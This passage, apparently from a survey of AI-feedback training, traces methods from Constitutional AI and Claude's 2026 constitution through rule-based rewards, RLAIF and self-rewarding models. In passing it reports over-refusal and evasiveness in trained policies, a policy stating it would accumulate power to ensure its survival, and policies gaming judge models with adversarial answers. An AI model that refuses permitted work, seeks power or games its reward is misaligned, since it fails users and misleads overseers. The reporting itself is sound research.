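The first policy became evasive even though its reward model used no human labels. In 2022 Anthropic had blamed evasiveness on crowdworkers who rewarded it, but evidently a judge model can produce the same fault if nothing in the reward favours being useful. The human helpfulness labels had been preventing this, so they still served a purpose in the new method.

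Both policies trained on the humanity principles expressed much less interest in power and survival than the standard policy. On a question about protecting something essential to survival, the standard policy's typical reply included building up its own power to deter others. A policy trained on the humanity principles said it would not deceive or harm anyone to ensure its survival. Kundu and colleagues scored the replies with the reward model they had trained on the five traits, not with human raters, so one set of AI labels was used to evaluate policies trained on another. They also stress that they measured what a model states, which may differ from how it would act.

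They describe the approach's biggest problem as leaving the model to decide what "good for humanity" means. The answer depends on its training text and will vary with language and era. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal analysis, adds that developers may struggle to detect the resulting bias before they release the model. Specific principles give tighter control over particular behaviour, but the link between their text and the trained model was still largely an assumption. According to *C3AI* (2025), researchers had not yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows the individual principles in its constitution.

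### The constitution in 2026

Anthropic first published a constitution for Claude, its commercial model, in May 2023. Like the 2022 lists, it consisted of standalone principles. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026), the company replaced it partly because Claude had trouble applying the guidelines to situations they did not cover.

The replacement, dated 21 January 2026, is more than 70 pages long and explains its reasoning in detail. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) prefer good judgment to strict rules in most cases and reserve firm prohibitions for a few extreme ones, such as helping with biological weapons. They argue that a narrow rule can teach a model a broad lesson that no one intended. In their example, a model that always recommends professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when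 this doesn't help the user, might learn to care more about protecting itself than about the person. The 2022 model that responded to a racist question by suggesting therapy had a similar habit.

The document's place in training has changed as well. In 2022 the principles guided the critiques and the judge, while the policy learned only from the revised replies and the rewards. Anthropic now uses the constitution at several stages of training. Claude generates material that helps later models learn and understand the document, conversations to which the document is relevant, and replies that fit its values. Claude also ranks possible replies, a direct continuation of the 2022 preference labelling. Anthropic's announcement does not include the number of these rankings or of any remaining human labels. The version of *Claude's Constitution* on Anthropic's website in late November 2026 still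 described the document's role in training as crucial.

There is some evidence that it helps to have a model learn the constitution itself. In May 2026 Anthropic reported on its alignment research blog that training Claude on documents about the constitution, and on stories of AIs behaving admirably, improved its results on alignment tests very different from the training material. Demonstrations of the desired behaviour were often not enough. Anthropic got better results from teaching Claude to explain why some actions were better than others. A 2022 preference label, such as 0.69 for one reply and 0.31 for the other, could not record those reasons.

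## Who else was training on model verdicts in the same months?

Two other groups were doing closely related work around the time Anthropic published Constitutional AI. Researchers at Stanford and DeepMind used GPT-3 to reward agents for how they played simple games, and their paper's submission deadline was eleven weeks before Anthropic's publication. OpenAI used GPT-4's verdicts to train GPT-4 sometime between August 2022 and March 2023.

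### GPT-3 as a referee

In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) tried describing an agent's goal to a language model instead of writing a reward function by hand or learning one from data, which normally takes many labelled examples. Some goals, such as negotiating in a "versatile" way, are easy to recognise but hard to write as a formula.

After each round of play, GPT-3 received a prompt with four parts: a description of the task, the user's description or examples of the behaviour they wanted, a text account of the agent's actions, and a question about whether those actions met the user's goal. GPT-3 answered yes or no, and a short program converted the answer to 1 or 0, which the agent learned from like any other reward. The agents were small neural networks, not language models. Even when negotiating, they chose among five coded moves, such as "propose"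 and "insist", rather than writing sentences.

In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other player rejects the split, neither gets anything. The agent played the second role for users with different ideas of a fair offer. One user might reject anything under 30% of the money, and another anything under 60%. GPT-3's prompt didn't state the threshold, but included either ten sample decisions marked as desirable or not, or a single one with a short explanation. With ten examples, GPT-3 and a small conventional model were both accurate. With one example, GPT-3 stayed accurate only if the explanation was included, and removing it lowered accuracy by about 32% on average.

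The researchers gave GPT-3 no examples for matrix games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. They named a goal, such as the greatest total welfare or equal rewards, and asked which outcomes met it. In the third task, two agents divided books, hats and balls. The researchers gave GPT-3 three annotated examples and asked it to judge whether one of the agents had negotiated in the chosen style.

| Task | GPT-3's verdicts correct | Baseline's verdicts correct | Accuracy of agents trained on GPT-3's verdicts | Accuracy of agents trained on the true reward |
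|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum Game | 91% | 67% | 90% | 100% |
| Matrix games | 61% | 19% | 88% | 100% |
| Negotiation | 90% | 50% | 80% | 84% |

The "true reward" is a formula the researchers wrote for each goal and did not show to GPT-3. The baseline in the matrix games is GPT-3 prompted without the goal, and in the other two tasks it is a small model trained on the same few examples. In the negotiations, that small model needed hundreds more examples to do as well as GPT-3.

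The accuracy of the verdicts did not always match the quality of the agents trained on them. In the matrix games, a verdict counted as wrong if it included any incorrect outcome, but an agent had to find only one good outcome, so mediocre verdicts still produced good agents. The reverse happened with the "versatile" negotiating style. The small baseline model judged almost every negotiation not versatile. About 70% of them were not, so its accuracy was close to GPT-3's, but an agent learns very little from a reward that is nearly always zero. GPT-2, which is less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size, was 15% less accurate at judging the negotiations, and the agents trained on its verdicts were 49% less accurate.

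Ten volunteers also each chose a negotiating style and annotated three examples of it. They rated the resulting agents 3.7 out of 5 on average for matching the style, against 1.6 for agents trained with the yes and no answers swapped. Agents trained to do the opposite are a weak comparison, but the result does show that GPT-3 could pick up a standard nobody had written a formula for.

### Was the method in the September draft?

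Kwon and colleagues use a language model as a stand-in reward function and present the idea as new. They cite OpenAI's and Anthropic's earlier RLHF papers but not Constitutional AI. Their paper appeared online on 27 February 2023, more than two months after Constitutional AI, so any claim that they had the idea first depends on the schedule of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which accepted the paper.

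ICLR's *Call For Papers* set 28 September 2022 as the deadline for full papers. The draft of *Reward Design with Language Models* submitted by then very probably included its method of rewarding agents with a prompted model's verdicts. The conference abstract is about little else, so adding the method later would have made it a different paper. Authors could revise their work during the discussion period, but the organisers compared each revision with the original submission, and reviewers could ignore changes that went well beyond its scope. Individual experiments may still have been added later.

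ICLR also opens submissions to public discussion during review, so someone at Anthropic could have read the anonymous draft that autumn. But they would have had little need for it, because Anthropic had been getting usable verdicts by prompting models since July.

The two methods are related, but GPT-3 judged one round of play at a time instead of choosing between two, so it produced no preference labels and there was no reward model to train on them. This is closer to what Google later called direct-RLAIF, in which the judge supplies the reward itself. Kwon and colleagues also used only yes and no answers, and left it to future work to turn the model's probabilities into graded rewards. Anthropic was already using probabilities as soft labels. Unlike Sparrow, however, Kwon and colleagues' method had a language model apply someone's standard from a prompt alone, and trained another system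 on the result.

Other work from 2022 is less similar. The *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning* (2024) groups this method with one that matches EAGER, which Carta, Lamprier and colleagues released in June 2022. In EAGER, a question-answering system rewards an agent for actions that help to reconstruct parts of its instructions. This reward measures progress on a task, whereas a preference label or a referee's verdict measures whether the behaviour was good by somebody's standard.

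### GPT-4 grades its own refusals

GPT-4 finished its initial training in August 2022, and OpenAI spent the months until March 2023 preparing it for release. According to the *GPT-4 System Card*, which OpenAI published with the launch, the company still relied mainly on rankings from human trainers and used them much as it had for InstructGPT.

An early version of GPT-4 behaved erratically where its trainers' instructions had been vague. It sometimes gave advice on committing crimes and sometimes refused harmless requests. In one example from the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), a user asks where to find cheap cigarettes. The early version declined to help people obtain "illegal or harmful products", while the released version warned about smoking and then suggested tobacco shops and duty-free.

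OpenAI dealt with this by adding what it called rule-based reward models. Each was GPT-4, with no extra training, given a prompt that contained the answer to be graded, sometimes the user's request, and a rubric written as a multiple-choice question. Each classifier was "zero-shot", meaning the prompt included no worked examples.

The rubric for refusals had 18 options, lettered A to R. Option A was a brief apology and a statement that the model couldn't help, with no reasons given. Option F was a refusal that passed judgment on the user, G was an evasive one, and J to P were various kinds of harmful content. OpenAI rewarded GPT-4 for refusing harmful requests in the desired style and for not refusing requests known to be safe. It also had its models rewrite harmful requests into harmless ones that were as similar as possible, and used the classifiers to check that GPT-4 would answer them.

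The classifier had to write its letter before explaining it, so the explanation could not improve the verdict. Constitutional AI's chain-of-thought version instead produced the reasoning before the verdict.

OpenAI added this reward to the ordinary reward model's score, and the two could conflict. It rewrote some of the conflicting human preference data and calculated how much weight the rubric's verdict needed to override the reward model's unwanted tendencies. The design is close to Sparrow's but uses a prompted judge instead of one trained on human labels, and the system card cites both Sparrow and Constitutional AI for it. As in Kwon and colleagues' work, the verdict concerned a single answer and went directly into the policy's reward.

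### Preference pairs from corrected errors

OpenAI also used GPT-4 to produce preference labels in the strict sense, to reduce closed-domain hallucinations. These occur when a model is told to rely only on a supplied text but adds information that isn't in it.

OpenAI mixed comparison pairs generated by GPT-4 into the data for its reward model, alongside the human rankings. Suppose GPT-4 summarises a news article about a closed bridge and includes a reopening date that isn't in the article. OpenAI prompts GPT-4 to list every hallucination in the summary, and it lists the date. OpenAI then prompts it to rewrite the summary without the listed errors, and GPT-4 checks the new version. If it finds nothing wrong, OpenAI keeps the two summaries as a pair, with the corrected one as the better answer. Otherwise the process repeats, up to five times.

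This is AI preference labelling, even though GPT-4 never compared the two answers side by side. The ranking was based on GPT-4 finding errors in one answer and none in the other. Anthropic's critiques and revisions, by contrast, had produced only examples for a model to imitate.

Labels made this way have two weaknesses. A rewrite that removes the invented date still counts as the better answer even if it also loses something useful. Errors that GPT-4 misses can remain in both versions, so the reward model learns nothing about them.

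The released GPT-4 scored 29 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 at avoiding closed-domain hallucinations and was 82% less likely to respond to requests for disallowed content. Neither figure isolates the effect of AI feedback, because GPT-4 was a much stronger model to begin with and OpenAI had changed many other things.

The timing is equally unclear, because the system card gives no starting date for either technique. OpenAI had GPT-4 from August 2022, four months before Constitutional AI appeared. But the three months between Constitutional AI's publication and GPT-4's launch were also long enough to write a rubric and add a new reward to an existing training process.

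### OpenAI's fuller account

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a later version of the rubric method in detail. Six of its ten authors are also listed as contributors to GPT-4's model safety work, and OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* confirms that the company had used such rewards since GPT-4's launch. But the method had changed by 2024, so the paper's details are only a rough guide to what OpenAI was doing in the winter of 2022.

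Vague instructions to human labellers were still a motive for training on model verdicts. When Mu and colleagues had people rank replies to users who mentioned self-harm, some favoured replies that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help users in other countries. The researchers had a similar complaint about Constitutional AI, where a principle such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the meaning of "harmful" to the judge model.

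They therefore broke OpenAI's policy into true-or-false statements called propositions, such as "contains a short apology" or "uses judgmental language". A grader model estimates the probability that each proposition is true of an answer. Written rules then rank answers by which propositions are true of them, depending on whether the request calls for a plain refusal, a sympathetic one or full compliance.

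The total reward for an answer adds these probabilities, each multiplied by a weight, to the score from a reward model trained on human helpfulness labels:

R(total) = R(helpfulness) + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

Here each φ is usually the probability of one proposition, and each w is its weight. (Some φ values are probabilities for whole classes of answer, such as "ideal".) To find the weights, the researchers had a model write four answers of known quality to each of about 6,700 prompts. They then minimised a penalty over pairs of these answers:

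penalty = max(0, 1 + R(worse answer) − R(better answer))

The penalty disappears once the better answer leads by at least 1. Suppose a user asks how to break into a neighbour's house. The helpfulness model scores a short, polite refusal 0.4 and a lecturing one 0.5, so the penalty is 1.1. Adding a weight of +1 for "refuses" and −1.5 for "judgmental" changes the totals. If the grader scores the polite refusal 0.98 and 0.02 on those two propositions, its total becomes 0.4 + 0.98 − 0.03 = 1.35. If the lecture scores 0.95 and 0.90, its total is 0.5 + 0.95 − 1.35 = 0.10. The polite refusal now leads by 1.25, so the penalty is zero. With only about 20 weights for each type of request, fitting takes a couple of minutes on an ordinary laptop.

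The researchers refined the grader's prompts using 518 answers labelled by people. The largest grader, comparable in size to GPT-4, judged 94% of the propositions correctly. A grader trained with about 0.5% as much computing power judged 75% correctly, and the smallest 44%. The 94% figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers tuned the prompts on the same answers.

Mu and colleagues then compared three policies. Evaluators who didn't know which model had written each answer judged whether it contained disallowed content and whether it refused a safe request. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two results, so it drops sharply if either is poor.

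| Training signal | Free of disallowed content | Safe requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human helpfulness labels only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| The same, plus human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| The same helpfulness labels, plus rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The policy trained on human safety labels was the safest of the three, and it lost on F1 only because it refused too often. Rule-based rewards beat helpfulness labels alone by 1.3 points, which could be chance. But that test used mostly safe prompts. On 790 unsafe prompts from a public collection of chats, Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard 2 classified as safe 86% of the answers from the helpfulness-only policy, 95% from the rule-based one and 99% from the one trained on human safety labels.

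In one respect this was a fairer comparison than Anthropic's in 2022, since the human labellers and the grader worked from the same policy. But the human labels were flawed, and the first model trained on them refused every safe request in the test. Labellers had included a refusal among the low-rated answers for only a third of the safe prompts, so the reward model barely learned that refusing could be a mistake. The researchers added refusals by hand and trained again, and the 91.7 comes from this second version. Some of the remaining gap may come from how the human-labelled dataset was built rather than from differences between human and model judgment.

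Rules of this kind suit refusals, where a company can spell out what it wants. Mu and colleagues doubted that the rules would work as well for something like essay quality, and suggested combining them with human preference labels for such tasks. *AutoRule* (2025) develops the approach by extracting the rules from a model's chain of thought instead of relying on people to write them, and *RightDiff* (2026) cites newer methods that score answers against rubrics.

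## What did Google find when it compared AI labels with human ones?

Constitutional AI changed both the labeller and the instructions, so it didn't show whether a model's labels are as good as people's for the same task. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) tested this at Google in *RLAIF*. They had a language model label pairs of answers that people had already labelled, then trained one policy on each set of labels.

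The first version of the paper, in September 2023, covered only summaries of Reddit posts. A longer version later that year added helpful and harmless dialogue and direct RLAIF. Lee and colleagues published the final version at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024, adding an experiment that used the same model as the judge and the starting policy.

The human labels came from public datasets. OpenAI had released 92,000 comparisons of summaries, and Anthropic had released more than 40,000 comparisons each for helpfulness and harmlessness. The judge was PaLM 2 L, a large Google model tuned to follow instructions but not trained by reinforcement learning. The policies and reward models were PaLM 2 XS, the extra-small version. The comparison is close to the clean test that Anthropic did not run, because both reward models learned from the same pairs.

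### Two readings for each label

The labelling prompt began with instructions and sometimes a few worked examples, followed by the post, two summaries numbered 1 and 2, and the words "Preferred Summary=". The researchers turned the model's probabilities for "1" and "2" into a soft label, as Anthropic had done with its lettered options. In some versions, the model wrote a chain of thought before giving the number.

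The researchers had the judge compare each pair in both orders and averaged the results, to cancel its bias towards one position. Suppose the judge compares a detailed summary of a post with a terse one, answering "1" if it prefers the first. With the detailed summary first, it gives "1" a probability of 0.80. With the terse summary first, it gives "1" a probability of 0.60, which leaves 0.40 for the detailed one. Either order alone would favour the summary that came first. The average for the detailed summary is (0.80 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.60, so the soft label is 0.60 to 0.40.

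If the judge instead gives "1" a probability of 0.99 in both orders, the average is 0.50, and the pair trains the reward model only to score the two summaries alike. Averaging therefore keeps a strong position bias from producing a wrong label, but the label is wasted. This probably happened often because, as Anthropic had found, a chain of thought pushes the judge's probabilities towards 0 or 1, and two contradictory verdicts near those extremes average to about 0.5.

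PaLM 2 L chose the same position in both orders for 18% of pairs, compared with 21% for PaLM 2 S and 56% for PaLM 2 XS. In those cases, PaLM 2 L chose the first summary 94% of the time, while PaLM 2 S and PaLM 2 XS chose the second 91% and 99% of the time. Because the direction of the bias varied, a fixed correction, such as always marking down the first summary, would have made the smaller models worse.

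Even the 18% is probably too low for the training data as a whole. Lee and colleagues measured it on pairs where the human labeller was confident. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that position bias is strongest when the two answers are close in quality.

Newer judges still have the problem, to very different degrees. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 models by showing them answers in both orders and measuring how far the share of wins for one position strayed from 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.2 percentage points and Qwen 3 8B by 19.2. Reasoning and frontier models generally did better, although GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 both exceeded the 5-point limit the researchers had predicted for them. This measure understates the problem, because a judge that wrongly favours the first answer half the time and the second the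 other half would get a perfect score.

Counting individual verdicts avoids that flaw. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) swapped the order within 1,120 pairs and found that the verdict failed to reverse in 25% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 76% for Llama 3 8B. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave order-dependent verdicts on 908 pairs of summaries, and on 794 of them it chose whichever summary came second. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave order-dependent verdicts on only 142 pairs, and its preference for one position was much weaker. Having the model judge each pair in both orders, as Google did in 2023, is still a sensible precaution.

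### Which prompts helped

Before training anything, the team tried different prompts on 3,000 to 4,000 pairs per task and measured how well the AI labels agreed with human ones. For summaries, the "detailed" instructions defined coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, while the basic ones only asked which summary was better.

| Prompt | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
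| Basic | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Basic, with chain of thought | 77.5% | 69.1% | 70.6% |
| Basic, with two examples | 75.7% | 66.8% | 72.1% |
| Detailed | 77.4% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Detailed, with chain of thought | 78.0% | 67.8% | 70.1% |

These differences are small. With about 3,500 pairs, each percentage has a standard error of roughly 0.7 points, and the team picked the best of about ten prompts on the same pairs it used to score them, which slightly inflates the winning score. The clearest effect was a drop in agreement from 77.4% to 69.8% when the team added eight examples to the detailed summary prompt, even though the researchers had picked the examples by hand.

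Sampling several chains of thought and averaging their verdicts did not help either, although it is the natural remedy for the overconfidence that Anthropic had reduced by clamping. With 16 samples, agreement on summaries fell from 78.0% to between 76.2% and 72.8%, with larger drops when the researchers allowed more randomness. More random explanations may simply be worse. In one of them, about the kittens, the model credited the terse summary with a detail that appeared only in the other.

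A modest gain in agreement may still matter. The team trained one policy on labels from the basic prompt and another on labels from the detailed prompt with a chain of thought. Human raters preferred the second policy's summaries 59% of the time, or 55% after a correction for length. Yet the second policy's reward model matched held-out human preferences less often, at 74.2% compared with 77.9% for the first. Lee and colleagues conclude that a reward model's accuracy is a poor predictor of how good the resulting policy will be, though a comparison of two policies is weak evidence for a general rule.

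### What the human raters preferred

For summaries and helpful dialogue, raters ranked several policies' answers to the same prompt, without ties. For harmless dialogue, they marked each answer as harmful or harmless, because many answers were equally safe and therefore hard to rank. Three people judged each set of answers.

Longer answers tend to win these comparisons, and both trained policies wrote longer summaries than the SFT baseline. The average was 164 characters for RLAIF and 161 for RLHF, against 132 for the baseline. To correct for this, the researchers fitted a curve that predicts the chance of winning from the ratio of the two lengths, and used it to estimate that chance at equal length.

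| Comparison | Raw result | Corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: RLAIF beats SFT baseline | 71% | 59% |
| Summaries: RLHF beats SFT baseline | 73% | 61% |
| Summaries: RLAIF beats RLHF | 50% | 47% |
| Helpful dialogue: RLAIF beats SFT baseline | 63% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: RLHF beats SFT baseline | 64% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: RLAIF beats RLHF | 52% | 50% |
| Harmless answers: SFT baseline | 64% | 64% |
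| Harmless answers: RLHF | 76% | 78% |
| Harmless answers: RLAIF | 88% | 91% |

AI labels did as well as human ones on the first two tasks and better on the third. The correction cuts the lead that each kind of training gave on summaries by more than half, but it cuts both leads about equally, so the comparison between them still holds.

The team also tried a fourth dataset, Stanford Human Preferences. Once they corrected for length, neither human nor AI labels meaningfully improved on the baseline.

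Reading the summaries revealed some differences that the win rates don't show. The RLHF policy sometimes invented plausible details, such as giving an author's age as 20 when the post didn't include it, while the RLAIF policy wrote run-on sentences more often. The RLAIF policy also made factual errors. In one post, a teenager had paid 5,000 kronor for a computer and about 2,000 for a monitor, but the RLAIF summary gave the price of the computer as 7,000.

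Combining human and AI labels brought no gain over human labels alone. The policy whose reward model was trained on both beat the SFT baseline 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone, a difference that could easily be chance. Lee and colleagues suggested other ways to combine the labels, such as training first on AI labels and then collecting human labels on the improved policy's answers.

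### How much does a tie prove?

Lee and colleagues call RLAIF and RLHF equally preferred because the difference between them was not statistically significant. The size of the study matters because a small enough one would show no significant difference between almost any two policies.

Google reports a p-value of 0.07 for the gap between the 71% result and the 68% for a policy trained with a smaller judge. A three-point gap gives that p-value with roughly 1,500 ratings per policy, or about 500 posts if three raters judged each. With a sample that size, a head-to-head score of 50% is compatible with a true figure from about 46% to 54%. The experiment therefore rules out a large advantage for human labels on summaries, but not a small one. The length-corrected score of 47% leans toward a small advantage for human labels.

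Results also varied between rating sessions. RLAIF with the detailed prompt and a chain of thought beat the baseline 71% of the time in the main evaluation and 67% in the comparison of prompts. This four-point difference is larger than the one between human and AI labels.

The summary task is nonetheless the fairest part of the comparison, because the model and the human labellers worked from similar definitions of quality. The definitions of coherence, accuracy and coverage in Google's detailed prompt closely follow the rubric that OpenAI had given its labellers for rating summaries.

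The harmlessness result is harder to interpret. Anthropic's crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies, but that can't easily explain why RLHF lost here, since a rater who only has to mark an answer as harmful or harmless will normally mark an evasive one harmless. Part of the 12-point lead may come from the format of the labels rather than the model's judgement. The human raters picked a single winner from each pair (a hard label), while the AI judge gave probabilities (soft labels). When two replies are equally safe, a person forced to choose picks one arbitrarily, and the reward model learns from that choice as if it were a real preference, whereas a judge can record something near 0.5. Bai and colleagues had found that soft labels worked much better than hard ones for this kind of data. Asking several people about each pair and using their split as a soft label would have separated the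 effect of the format from that of the model's judgement.

The RLHF arm also mixed human and AI judgment. To choose the final checkpoint of every policy, including those trained on human labels, the team had a language model compare several candidates with the baseline, and then the researchers read about a dozen examples themselves.

### Is 78% agreement as good as a person?

On summaries, the AI judge agreed with human labels 78% of the time. Lee and colleagues compare this with an estimate that people agree with one another 73–77% of the time and conclude that the judge did well, but the two figures measure different things.

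The human estimate comes from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020), from the OpenAI project that produced the dataset. Labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Both figures cover pairs of summaries written by the same model, at every level of labeller confidence. Google kept only the easy pairs, which labellers had rated 1, 2, 8 or 9 on a nine-point scale where both ends meant high confidence.

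Agreement among people depends heavily on difficulty. In OpenAI's data, it ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labellers on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. Stiennon and colleagues also set a confidence threshold for each labeller so that labels above it would match the researchers' choices 80% of the time. These thresholds may differ from Google's cut-off, but 80% is a better comparison for PaLM 2 L than 73–77%. By that standard, the model came close to a human labeller but did not do better than one.

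For dialogue, where the best prompts reached 69% and 72% agreement with human labels, Lee and colleagues don't report how often humans agreed with each other. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) includes a small check using prompts from Anthropic's dataset. Two of the researchers labelled 200 pairs of answers and agreed on 78.0% of them. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, agreed with one of them on 75.5% and with the other on 75.0%. With only 200 pairs, a gap of three points could be chance. The result is consistent with the model being about as good a judge as a second person, or slightly worse.

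Few studies have replicated the comparison more broadly on stronger models. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no study has examined the balance of human and AI labels for RLHF across broad domains, and that researchers have not fully established where AI labels do better.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is the closest large test, and it examined how to combine human and AI labels. The team assembled 40 million preference pairs and trained reward models on 26 million of them. People labelled a small set under strict rules, which let them use search engines and language models but not leave the decision to a model. To label each new pair, the team showed several judge models similar pairs that people had labelled. In tests that changed parts of the method, both the human labels and the human-guided AI labels mattered. The 8-billion-parameter reward model beat all earlier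 open ones on seven benchmarks.

This doesn't contradict Google's finding of no gain from mixing labels. Google trained one reward model on both kinds, whereas Liu and colleagues used the human labels to guide the judges and to find the pairs that the reward model got wrong. They also chose examples to suit each pair, while Google used the same hand-picked examples throughout. Their evidence mostly concerns reward models, so it leaves open whether AI labels alone would produce an equally good policy.

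### Direct RLAIF

In direct RLAIF the judge's expected score for an answer takes the place of the reward model's. The prompt for summaries defines 1 as awful and 10 as perfect. If P(1) is the probability that the judge gives to a score of 1, and so on, the expected score is

s = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10)

With a straight-line rescaling to the range from −1 to 1, the reward is

r = (s − 5.5) / 4.5

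Suppose the judge gives one summary a 20% chance of a 6, a 50% chance of a 7 and a 30% chance of an 8. The expected score is 1.2 + 3.5 + 2.4 = 7.1, and the reward is 0.36. Another summary has a 30% chance of a 6, a 50% chance of a 7 and a 20% chance of an 8, so its expected score is 6.9 and its reward is 0.31. The most likely score is 7 for both, but the rewards differ, so the policy can still learn from the difference.

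Running a large judge throughout training would have taken a lot of computation, so the team used a small one, PaLM 2 XS. Raters preferred summaries from direct RLAIF to the baseline's 74% of the time, compared with 68% for ordinary RLAIF using labels from the same model. When raters compared the two methods' summaries with each other, they chose those from direct RLAIF 60% of the time, or 56% after correction for length.

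For helpful dialogue, direct RLAIF beat the baseline 66% of the time. The judge and the starting policy were identical copies of the instruction-tuned PaLM 2 XS, so the model had improved on its own answers using its own scores. The judge stayed fixed while the policy improved.

Lee and colleagues suggest that direct RLAIF did better because a reward model loses some of the judge's information. Another plausible explanation is that direct RLAIF scores one summary at a time, so the order of the summaries can't affect the result. PaLM 2 XS was a very poor judge of pairs, choosing the same position in both orders more than half the time. The experiment removed the reward model and changed the judge's task at the same time, so its results can't separate the two explanations.

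The advantage also depends on the judge's scores varying. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) describes what happens when a judge gives every answer to a prompt the same score, under a training method that rewards answers for scoring higher than others to the same prompt. If eight answers all score 8, the scores give the policy no direction. A reward model trained on contrasting pairs can still separate such answers, because it learned to detect small differences.

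A policy may also learn to get higher scores from the judge without improving. While preparing the experiments in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers found that policies trained with judge models tended to write adversarial answers designed to score highly. The researchers added a rule and formatting safeguards to their prompts to prevent this.

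Researchers have nonetheless kept developing the method. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes a version in which the judge reasons before it gives a reward and can score answers one at a time, in pairs or in longer lists. This judge is first trained by reinforcement learning, whereas Google used its judge without further training.

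## How does a self-rewarding model judge its own answers?

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) at Meta and New York University went a step beyond Google's direct RLAIF by letting the judge change along with the policy. They trained one model to answer prompts and score answers, tuned it on its own scores, and used the improved model as the judge in the next round. They argued that human labels may limit a reward model to human-level performance, and that a frozen reward model can't improve alongside the policy.

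### Teaching one model to answer and to score

Yuan and colleagues started with Llama 2 70B, Meta's pretrained model with 70 billion parameters. Their human data came from Open Assistant, a public dataset in which people wrote several answers to each prompt and ranked them. They took 3,200 top-ranked answers as examples for the model to imitate. The SFT baseline is a model fine-tuned on these examples alone.

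Examples of judging took more work, because Open Assistant contains rankings but no scores or reasons. The researchers had the SFT baseline write a short justification and a score out of 5 for each human answer, and kept the results only where the scores put the answers in the same order as the human ranking. They also discarded some examples with a score of 4, because that score was so common. This left 1,630 examples for training and 541 for testing. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 2 on both the answers and the judging examples to produce a model called M1.

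The judge prompt tells the model to score an answer by adding one point for each of five criteria. An answer earns the first point for being relevant, the second for covering a substantial part of the question, and the third for dealing usefully with the question's basic elements. It earns the fourth for being clear, well organised and written from an AI assistant's perspective, and the fifth for showing expert knowledge with nothing superfluous.

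The prompt's wording mattered a great deal. The SFT baseline agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs with this prompt, but on only 26.6% with an older prompt that described each score from 1 to 5 as a separate category. The lower figure is far below the 50% expected from random guessing, perhaps because tied scores counted as misses, though the scores were also slightly negatively correlated with the human rankings.

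### One prompt through the loop

Suppose a new prompt is about how to recover a deposit from a landlord. The model writes four answers and scores each one three times because its scores vary between attempts.

| Answer | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 5, 4 | 4.33 |
| B | 3, 4, 3 | 3.33 |
| C | 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 |
| D | 3, 2, 3 | 2.67 |

The best and worst answers, A and D, become a preference pair, and the other two are discarded. If the highest and lowest average scores are equal, the prompt produces no pair.

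The model then learns from the pair by direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, devised to avoid training a separate reward model. Their derivation starts from the usual goal of RLHF, a high reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. For any reward r, the policy that does best on this goal has a known form:

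π(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Here π(y) is the probability that the policy writes answer y, π₀(y) is the probability under the starting model, β sets the size of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z

Z is impractical to compute, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But it is the same for both answers to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so Z cancels. What remains is a loss that depends only on probabilities the two models can supply. If w is the winning answer and l the losing one,

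loss = −log σ(β log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − β log(π(l)/π₀(l)))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), the same curve that turned score gaps into probabilities for the reward model.

Yuan and colleagues set β to 0.1. At the start of a round, the policy and the starting model are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. Suppose that after some training the policy is 7.4 times as likely as before to write answer A and 1/55 as likely to write answer D. The logarithms are then about 2 and −4, and multiplying them by β gives implied rewards of 0.2 and −0.4. The gap is 0.6, σ(0.6) is 0.65, and the loss has fallen to 0.44.

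Each update makes A more likely and D less likely, and it is stronger when the policy currently favors D. In this example, the strength is 0.5 at the start and 0.35 once A leads by 0.6, and it would be 0.65 if D led by 0.6. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model's text could degenerate without this weighting.

DPO in this form uses only which answer won, so a pair whose average scores differ by 0.33 counts as much as one whose averages differ by 3. *Online Self-Preferring Language Models* (2024) criticizes self-rewarding and similar methods for this. Anthropic and Google had kept some information about how far apart the two answers were in their soft labels.

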